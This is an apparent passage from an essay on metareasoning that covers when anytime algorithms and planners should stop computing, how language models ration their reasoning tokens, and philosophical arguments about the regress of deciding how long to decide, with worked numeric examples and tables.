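Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, therefore use a profile that depends on the quality reached so far. For a current answer of quality *qᵢ*, it gives the probability Pr(*qⱼ* | *qᵢ*, Δ*t*) of having an answer of quality *qⱼ* after running for a further time Δ*t*. If *U*(*q*, *t*) is the utility of using an answer of quality *q* at time *t*, the best attainable expected utility is

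$$V(q_i,t)=\max\Big\{\,U(q_i,t),\ \sum_j \Pr(q_j\mid q_i,\Delta t)\,V(q_j,t+\Delta t)\Big\}.$$

The first option is to stop and the second is to continue for one more step. Dynamic programming solves this equation backwards from the last possible moment, when the agent has to stop. The agent can do this once in advance and store the decisions in a table. The computation grows with the number of time steps times the square of the number of quality levels.

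For example, a delivery robot can plan its route for up to three minutes, and each minute of delay subtracts 3 points. A poor plan is worth 10 points, a fair one 12 and a good one 30. In each minute, a poor plan becomes fair with probability ½ and a fair plan becomes good with probability ½. The table gives the best decision and its expected value, leaving out points already lost to delay.

| Current plan | 1 minute left | 2 minutes left | 3 minutes left |
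|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Stop: 10 | Continue: 11 | Continue: 13 |
| Fair | Continue: 18 | Continue: 21 | Continue: 22.5 |
| Good | Stop: 30 | Stop: 30 | Stop: 30 |

With one minute left, continuing from a fair plan is worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 30 − 3 = 18 points, more than the 12 from using it now. Continuing from a poor plan is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 12 − 3 = 8, less than the 10 from using it now, so the robot should stop. With two minutes left, a poor plan has time to become good, and continuing is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 18 − 3 = 11, so the robot should continue.

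A robot that starts with a poor plan and follows this table earns 13 points on average. Under the one-step rule, it would stop immediately and earn 10, because the first improvement is worth only 2 points and happens half the time. If it always planned for exactly three minutes, it would average 11.75.

Hansen and Zilberstein also show that the one-step rule is optimal if, for example, the expected gain from each further step never rises as the answer improves, and the utility lost to the time each step takes never falls. The robot's planner violates the first condition, since going from fair to good is worth much more than going from poor to fair. They mention a real algorithm for probabilistic inference that behaves similarly and is expected to make little progress at first and substantial progress later.

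Checking can be expensive too, for instance if the robot has to simulate its plan to find out how good it is. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore let the policy choose how long to run next and whether to check at the end of that time or act without looking. If each check costs 1 point, the robot's main options are:

| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Use the poor plan at once | 10 |
| Check after one minute and again after two | 11 |
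| Plan for three minutes without checking | 11.75 |
| Plan for two minutes, then check once | 12 |

The check after one minute is wasted, because the plan can only be poor or fair by then and the robot would continue in both cases. After two minutes, a check can change the decision: the robot stops if the plan is poor or good, and continues if it is fair. If a check lost the robot more than 1.25 points, planning for the full three minutes without checking would be best.

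The method assumes that future progress depends only on current quality and that the agent can measure this quality, which is often difficult. For example, a 100-kilometre tour may be the shortest route through one set of cities and a poor route through another, and an agent that knew the shortest length would have little reason to keep searching. Hansen and Zilberstein note that an error bound, such as ARA*'s certificate, can serve as the measure of quality. But that bound can tighten without any change in the path, so an agent that treated the bound as quality might keep computing to tighten it without improving its action.

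### Choosing simulations as a decision process

Planners such as UCT have to decide which action to simulate next as well as when to stop. Hay and colleagues treat this as a decision process of its own, which they call the metalevel problem. Its states are the results of all the computations so far. In each state, the agent can perform another computation at a cost of *c* or stop and take the action that looks best. If *N* is the number of computations before it stops, *S_N* is the state it stops in, and μᵢ is the expected utility of action *i* in that state, a policy's value is

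$$\mathbb{E}\left[-cN+\max_i\mu_i(S_N)\right].$$

The best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. If perfect information would improve the decision by 3 points on average and each computation lowers utility by 0.1 points, the average is at most 30. But a single run can take many more computations, and the agent may rationally lose more utility to computation than the decision is worth.

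Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, where the two rates are equally likely. A success earns 1 point and each simulation deducts 0.006. The best policy is to simulate the second action until its successes and failures differ by two. Each pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of producing one success and one failure, which leaves the agent as uncertain as before. (The paper gives 1/3, but the two possible orders give 2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/9.) In about one run in 290, the agent is still undecided after 14 simulations. It has then lost 0.084 points, slightly more than the 0.083 it would gain on average from knowing the second action's success rate. It should still continue, because it can't recover those points and its prospects are the same as at the start.

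In other problems, the number of computations has a firm limit. If one action has a known success rate and the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs at most 1/(4*c*) − 3 computations. For *c* = 0.001, the limit is 247.

### Why UCB is a poor rule for simulations

UCT chooses simulations using a rule called UCB1, which adds a bonus to the average reward. Researchers developed UCB1 for bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses between gambling machines with unknown payoffs and wants a high total payoff. Simulated rewards don't count towards that total, which was also Feldman and Domshlak's objection to UCT.

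Hay and colleagues point out that UCB1 avoids simulating actions with low estimates, even when a surprising result for one of them could change the decision. They also note that it has no stopping rule, because bandit theory assumes that the trials continue forever.

Choosing computations differs from bandit problems in more than the size of the exploration bonus. In some bandit problems, an optimal player can score each machine using only its own record and play the machine with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show by example that no such scores work for choosing computations. In their example, action A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, action B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and action C has a known value. The agent can learn the exact value of A or B for 0.2 points each.

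| Known value of C | Stop now | Check A first | Check B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The agent should check A first when C is worth −2, but B first when C is worth 1, because it can then fall back on C if B turns out badly. Scores based only on A's and B's own records would put them in the same order both times, since only C's value has changed.

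The optimal policy usually takes too much computation to find, so Hay and colleagues propose an approximation called the blinkered policy. It considers any number of further computations, but assumes that all of them will concern the same action. It would solve the earlier lamp problem, where both calculations concern the right button. The researchers tested it on problems with 25 actions whose success rates were unknown, running 1,000 trials at each level of the penalty for computing. The blinkered policy lost significantly less than all the others, counting both bad choices and the penalty for sampling. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty fell, because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice. UCB1 did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule.

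The clearest evidence against UCB1 comes from a second experiment, which gave every method the same number of samples, between 200 and 2,000, so that only the choice of samples differed. Over 10,000 trials, UCB1 was always considerably worse than two rules based on the value of information.

Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a Go program, to choose simulations of the first move by their estimated value and use ordinary UCT for all later moves. Their version stopped when no simulation seemed worth more than a fixed threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. On a 9 × 9 board, with a nominal 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of 1,000 games against Pachi's UCT engine, which is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The advantage was smaller with fewer simulations, when stopping early led to poor moves, and with more, when the saved simulations were worth little. The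 program differed from UCT in both how it chose simulations and when it stopped, so we can't tell from this result how much each change contributed.

The method covers only the first move because simulations deeper in the tree have a different purpose, estimating a position's value accurately. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) objects that this makes the theory incomplete as an account of tree search, and proposes a probabilistic model of the whole tree.

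### Predicting progress during the run

Hansen and Zilberstein's table of decisions requires a performance profile, and building one can mean solving more than a thousand similar problems to completion. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) replaces the profile with a forecast from the current run. Its controller records the answer's quality about every tenth of a second and fits a curve to these measurements. It stops when no future point on the curve has a higher utility than the current answer, after subtracting a penalty for time.

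For example, suppose an algorithm's answers are worth 60, 76, 84 and 88 points after one, two, three and four seconds. Each gain is half the previous one, so a fitted curve might predict 90 points after five seconds and never more than 92. If each second of delay subtracts 3 points, the controller stops after four seconds, because the predicted gain from a fifth is only 2 points.

Svegliato and colleagues compared their controller with Hansen and Zilberstein's methods on the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. The table shows the average utility lost relative to stopping at the best moment, across 50 problems of each size.

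| Number of cities | Forecast, all future steps | Profile, all future steps | Forecast, next step only | Profile, next step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 14.3% | 33.8% |
| 70 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 29.2% | 54.4% |
| 90 | 1.4% | 3.7% | 37.4% | 55.6% |

Looking beyond the next step made much more difference than the source of the prediction. The forecasts also did better than the profiles, although Hansen and Zilberstein had proved their profile-based policy optimal. Their proof assumes an exact profile, but a real profile averages over many problems and may fit the current one badly. The forecasts had a larger advantage for a simulated robot that had to find a safe path. On one map of a coal mine, when both controllers looked beyond the next step, the forecasting one scored 87.9 and the profile-based one 56.0.

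The researchers still had to choose the type of curve, and they chose curves that suit algorithms with diminishing returns. Such a forecast would probably be wrong for an algorithm that makes no progress for a minute and then improves suddenly. An agent with a profile built from earlier runs could predict the improvement and wait for it.

### Language models that ration their reasoning

For a language model, a computation is more written reasoning. Its value is any increase in the probability of a correct answer, minus a penalty for the number of tokens used. If longer reasoning makes a particular answer less accurate, its value is negative even without the penalty.

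A model that answers many questions with a limited supply of tokens has to spend them where they help most. Suppose that its accuracy on two questions depends on the number of tokens as follows:

| Tokens | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 60% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 75% |

If the model splits 4,000 tokens equally between the two questions, it gets 0.96 + 0.60 = 1.56 answers right on average. If it spends 1,000 on the easy question and 3,000 on the hard one, it gets 1.70. A stopping rule that deducts 0.05 of a correct answer for every 1,000 tokens can find this split without comparing the questions. The model stops after 1,000 tokens on the easy question, because the next 1,000 would add only 0.01, but continues to 3,000 on the hard one, because the second and third thousand add 0.20 and 0.15.

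De Sabbata and colleagues use Russell and Wefald's value of computation as the standard for how much a language model should reason. This standard is hard to meet because the model has to predict the gains from reasoning about a question it hasn't yet answered. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions, which suggests that current practice falls short of the standard.

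A different approach is to train a model to have a good answer ready whenever someone interrupts it. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi and colleagues (2025) train a model to maximise its expected score when the token budget is drawn from a probability distribution. They compare three distributions: "base" always uses the largest budget, "uniform" makes all budgets equally likely, and "linear" makes each budget's probability proportional to its size.

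The distribution determines which model counts as better. Suppose that two models have the following scores at four budgets:

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Base | Uniform | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 41.3 | 47 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 50 | 53 | 53 | 45.8 | 48.7 |

Model A is better under the base distribution, and model B is better under the other two. Training for the largest budget alone would therefore favour A, even though B gives much better answers when someone stops it early.

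Qi and colleagues tested their models on questions from the AMC and AIME mathematics competitions, sampling 320 chains of reasoning for each question. All three versions beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for training reasoning models, at every budget. Since this includes the base version, much of the improvement must come from something other than training on shorter budgets. Qi and colleagues attribute it to optimising the reasoning and the final answer separately and to a technique that reduces random variation in the training signal. Comparing the three versions gives better evidence about training for interruption. The uniform version did best at small budgets and the three had similar scores at large ones, which indicates that this training helps mainly when the budget is small.

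This training raises the model's performance profile, but someone else still has to decide when the model stops. It also changes when the model should stop. In the example, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds 20 points for model A and 10 for model B. If the extra tokens are only justified by a gain of more than 15 points, A should continue and B should stop.

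## Does choosing when to stop change what the agent maximises?

An agent that stops thinking to save time usually misses a better answer. To describe what such an agent maximises, we need to separate outcome utility from net utility. Outcome utility is the value of the chosen action's results, ignoring the thinking that led to it. Net utility is outcome utility minus the utility lost by spending time thinking.

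*Learning to select computations* describes a simple problem in which the two differ. An agent has to predict which of two outcomes will occur, and it gains 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Before answering, it can gather pieces of evidence, losing a fixed number of points for each. The probability that a piece points to a given outcome equals the probability that the outcome will occur, which the agent doesn't know. Suppose the agent initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely and loses 0.1 points for each piece of evidence.

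| Pieces of evidence | Chance of a correct prediction | Outcome utility | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The best policy here is to gather one piece of evidence and then predict, even though the agent knows that two more pieces would make it right more often. It doesn't know which prediction they would lead to, so it never picks an action that it currently believes is the worse one. But the action it takes is worse on average than the one it would have found with the extra evidence.

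The utility lost to thinking time also doesn't affect which action the agent chooses when it stops. By then the time has already been spent, so the loss is the same for every action. The agent therefore takes the action with the highest expected outcome utility, given what it knows so far.

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) builds a philosophical position on this separation. Its example is a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. This traveller may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up in a mediocre one. Thorstad counts the effort of thinking when judging the method but not the booking, so the method can be rational because it saves effort, while the booking is irrational because a better room was available. Most researchers on bounded rationality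 instead follow the economist Herbert Simon, who called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

### The best time to stop

A simple model shows how far an agent that stops well falls short of the best action. Suppose that after *t* seconds, the quality of its answer is 1 − e^(−*kt*). A perfect answer has quality 1, and *k* measures how fast the remaining gap shrinks. If each second costs *c*, net utility is

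$$N(t)=1-e^{-kt}-ct.$$

The agent should continue as long as quality is rising faster than cost, that is, while *k*e^(−*kt*) is greater than *c*. Setting the two equal gives the best stopping time and the gap in quality that remains:

$$t^{*}=\frac1k\ln\frac kc,\qquad e^{-kt^{*}}=\frac ck.$$

These formulas apply when *k* is greater than *c*. Otherwise even the first moment of thinking costs more than it adds, and the agent should act at once. For *c* = 0.1, the results are:

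| Speed *k* | Best stopping time (seconds) | Remaining gap | Cost of time | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

With *k* = 1, the agent could get a nearly perfect answer by thinking for ten seconds. But it would lose 1 point for the time taken, so its net utility would be about 0, the same as if it hadn't thought at all. Small errors in timing hardly matter. Stopping after 1.8 or 2.9 seconds instead of 2.3 loses about 0.015 points.

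The model assumes that returns diminish steadily and that the agent knows *k*. It wouldn't suit the delivery robot whose planner improved slowly at first and quickly later.

### A faster machine or a longer deadline

An agent can get more computation from a faster machine or from a longer deadline, and the two have different limits. As *k* grows, the gap *c*/*k* between the agent's answer and the best one goes to zero. The agent performs an amount of computation *kt** equal to ln(*k*/*c*), which grows much more slowly than the machine's speed. If *k*/*c* is 10, for example, making the machine a hundred times as fast only triples the computation, and the agent stops sooner.

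A longer deadline on the same machine soon stops helping. With *k* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the agent reaches a quality of 0.63 under a one-second deadline and 0.86 under a two-second one. Under any deadline longer than 2.3 seconds, it stops after 2.3 seconds with a quality of 0.90. The underlying algorithm would converge on the best answer if it kept running, but the agent always stops it first. So if we index a family of such agents by the time they may use, the family does not converge on the best action, and the second step in the argument from the family is false.

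A faster machine closes the gap in this model only because the agent loses utility for each second it computes. If it instead loses utility for each step of computation, as when a language model's user may pay for each token, a faster machine doesn't reduce the gap. Suppose that quality after *n* steps is 1 − e^(−*n*) and each step reduces utility by 0.1. The agent then stops with a gap of 0.1 on any machine, and only a smaller loss per step would reduce it.

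Whether an agent that maximises net utility has a different goal depends on the source of the time penalty. In a game with a clock, a second spent on one move doesn't reduce utility in itself, but it leaves less time for later moves. Suppose an agent with *k* = 1 has two seconds for two decisions. Spending both seconds on one decision gives a total quality of 0.86, while spending one on each gives 1.26. An agent that subtracts a penalty of about 0.37 points per second will stop after one second each time and get the higher total. This agent uses the penalty only as a means of maximising outcome utility over the whole game.

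The delay is part of the outcome for Horvitz's patient, who is short of breath while the program runs. If we include such delays and later decisions in the outcome, an agent that chooses well when to stop may be maximising the utility of the outcome. But if the owner subtracts the price of electricity from a utility function that counts only delivered parcels, the agent maximises the utility of deliveries minus that price, rather than deliveries alone.

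### Deciding how long to decide

In the model, the agent knew its best stopping time without computing it, but finding that time takes computation. Suppose *k* is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, and the agent can find out which before it starts on the problem itself. If this took no time, its average net utility would be 0.869. If it doesn't find out, its best option is to think for 1.2 seconds every time, which gives 0.780. The agent would lose the difference of 0.089 in about 0.9 seconds of delay, so if it needs longer than this to identify *k*, it would do better with the fixed time. If it doesn't know how long identifying *k* will take, it must decide whether to try, and making that decision well also takes time.

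Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, describes this regress as a series of problems. The original problem, *P*, is to choose an action *X* that makes a payoff Π(*X*) large. The next, *F*(*P*), is to choose how much effort *T* to spend looking for that action. If each unit of effort costs *C*, the agent should make

$$\mathbb{E}\{\Pi[X(T)]\}-CT$$

as large as possible. *F*²(*P*) then asks how much effort to spend on choosing *T*, and so on without end. Conlisk asks why an agent that can't solve *P* exactly should be able to solve *F*(*P*), which is often more complicated.

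*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes the same objection to metareasoning. Subtracting a penalty from each policy's utility for the computation needed to evaluate it creates another problem for a perfectly rational agent, and the penalty doesn't include the computation needed to solve that new problem. The paper concludes that metareasoning is useful for tasks such as allocating resources in advance but is an inadequate model of bounded rationality. The extra computation can be large in practice. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three central metareasoning problems, including how to divide deliberation among several possible actions, are computationally hard.

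### Good's standard and Conlisk's compromise

In 1971, I. J. Good defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality, the ordinary kind, ignores those costs. By Good's definition, an agent that stops with a gap of *c*/*k* hasn't failed, because closing the gap would lower its net utility. But the definition doesn't explain how an agent could meet this standard.

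Russell and Subramanian interpret type II rationality as choosing the best of all the deliberations an agent could carry out before a single decision. Picking that deliberation may take an enormous amount of computation, and Good's own method for chess was fairly simple but far from optimal. They find it hard to see how a type II agent could justify such a shortcut if only one decision counts. Their own standard, bounded optimality, compares whole programs, so the computation a program uses for metareasoning automatically counts against it.

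Conlisk advises economists to study *P* and *F*(*P*) and, at least at first, to ignore the rest of the series. He argues that how much to think about a decision is a sensible question about behaviour, while *F*²(*P*) seems overly convoluted. Some models assume that people choose the best *T*, and Conlisk considers whether learning could justify this. A person who faces many similar problems might adjust *T* by experience until it is right. This works only if the same *T* is best for all of the problems, a condition he calls delicate. The condition fails in the example with three possible speeds, where the best time ranges from 0.07 to 2.3 seconds. Conlisk therefore allows that the assumption may be only a convenient compromise, though still an improvement on models that ignore the time and effort thinking takes.

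### Can the regress end?

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, proves that a model can include every level of the regress. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a payment that is nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The number determines the payment, but the agent is uncertain until it works out whether the number is prime. Lipman represents this uncertainty by letting the agent consider logically inconsistent possibilities, which it can rule out by computing.

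The model grows in rounds:

1. Begin with the two actions and the agent's uncertainty about which is better.
2. Add every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, such as testing the number with a calculator.
3. Add the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, such as whether the calculator can handle 500 digits.
4. Add every procedure for reducing the new uncertainty, and repeat.

Even infinitely many rounds may not complete the list. A procedure could run a computation about the uncertainty from round one, then one about round two, and so on through every round, so no single round would contain it. Lipman therefore continues the construction past all the finite rounds, using the infinite ordinal numbers, and proves that it eventually reaches a stage where nothing new appears. The proof limits how many levels of uncertainty one computation can draw on, because without a limit there would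 always be possible procedures that the uncertainty in the model did not cover.

Ordinary counting is enough under stricter conditions. Each computation must have finitely many possible results and draw on a limited number of levels, and the number of steps a procedure takes must be bounded. A computer with a deadline seems to satisfy these conditions.

Once the list is complete, the agent chooses the procedure it perceives to be best, and no higher level remains to be considered. Lipman concludes that we can consistently model an agent with limited rationality as using an "optimal" procedure. The rounds are the modeller's work, and Lipman doesn't claim that the agent goes through them itself. The proof doesn't show how to construct the list, and the agent's perceptions may be badly wrong. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve all the uncertainty about itself.

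Thorstad objects that such models become less relevant to the problems real agents face as more levels are added. The result also rules out little behaviour, because it places almost no restrictions on what the agent perceives, so nearly any choice could be the one that seemed best. Conlisk reports a similar complaint that utility maximisation in general has little empirical content without strong further assumptions about the utility function.

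A real program ends the regress more simply. At the top level, it follows a fixed rule that takes little compute, such as "think for 1.2 seconds", and doesn't evaluate that rule. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the regress Hamlet's problem and recommends accepting a less than optimal choice at the highest level, because "at some level, one has to take one's chances".

Thorstad agrees that an agent should make some decisions without deliberating about how to make them, but he thinks this needs an argument. Taking the first option that is good enough doesn't by itself end the regress, because someone has to decide what counts as good enough. A program's designer usually decides this beforehand, as with Hansen and Zilberstein's table of stopping decisions. Design takes time too, but the same work serves many runs. If each second loses 0.1 points, an hour of design work loses 360 points.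 A rule that gains 0.05 points per decision makes up for this after 7,200 decisions, whether or not a better rule exists.

### When the price of time changes

Suppose we observe that an agent with *k* = 1 always stops after 2.3 seconds when each second costs 0.1 points. Three descriptions fit:

- The price is part of its utility function, so the agent maximises net utility.
- The agent maximises outcome utility under a constraint, which is that it may spend at most 0.23 points on thinking about each decision.
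- The stopping time is a fact about the algorithm, because a programmer wrote "2.3 seconds" into the code.

Much as one program could belong to several families, these agents behave identically at the original price but differently at any other. The table gives each agent's thinking time, with its net utility in brackets.

| Price per second | Price in the utility function | Spending limit of 0.23 | Fixed time |
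|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 s (0.94) | 23 s (0.77) | 2.3 s (0.88) |
| 0.1 | 2.3 s (0.67) | 2.3 s (0.67) | 2.3 s (0.67) |
| 0.5 | 0.69 s (0.15) | 0.46 s (0.14) | 2.3 s (−0.25) |

When the penalty per unit of time falls, the agent with a limit on its total time penalty uses its whole allowance, because outcome utility always favours a little more quality. When the penalty per unit of time rises, the agent with a fixed running time keeps computing even after the penalty for continuing exceeds the value of the improvement.

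If the constraint limits seconds instead of points, changing the number of points deducted per second won't distinguish the constrained agent from a program with 2.3 seconds written into its code, because both will still stop after 2.3 seconds. Raising the limit will distinguish them, because the agent will then think for longer and the program won't.

The experiment works only if the new price reaches the part of the program that decides when to stop. Suppose a designer works out which stopping decisions maximise net utility at a price of 0.1 and stores them in a table. The program will keep using that table after the price changes, so it behaves like the agent with the fixed time until someone recalculates the decisions. The designer maximised net utility, but the running program doesn't adjust its behaviour to do so. Similarly, if a language model learned when to stop from a penalty on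 each token, doubling the price its owner pays won't shorten its reasoning unless the price is one of the model's inputs or the owner retrains it.
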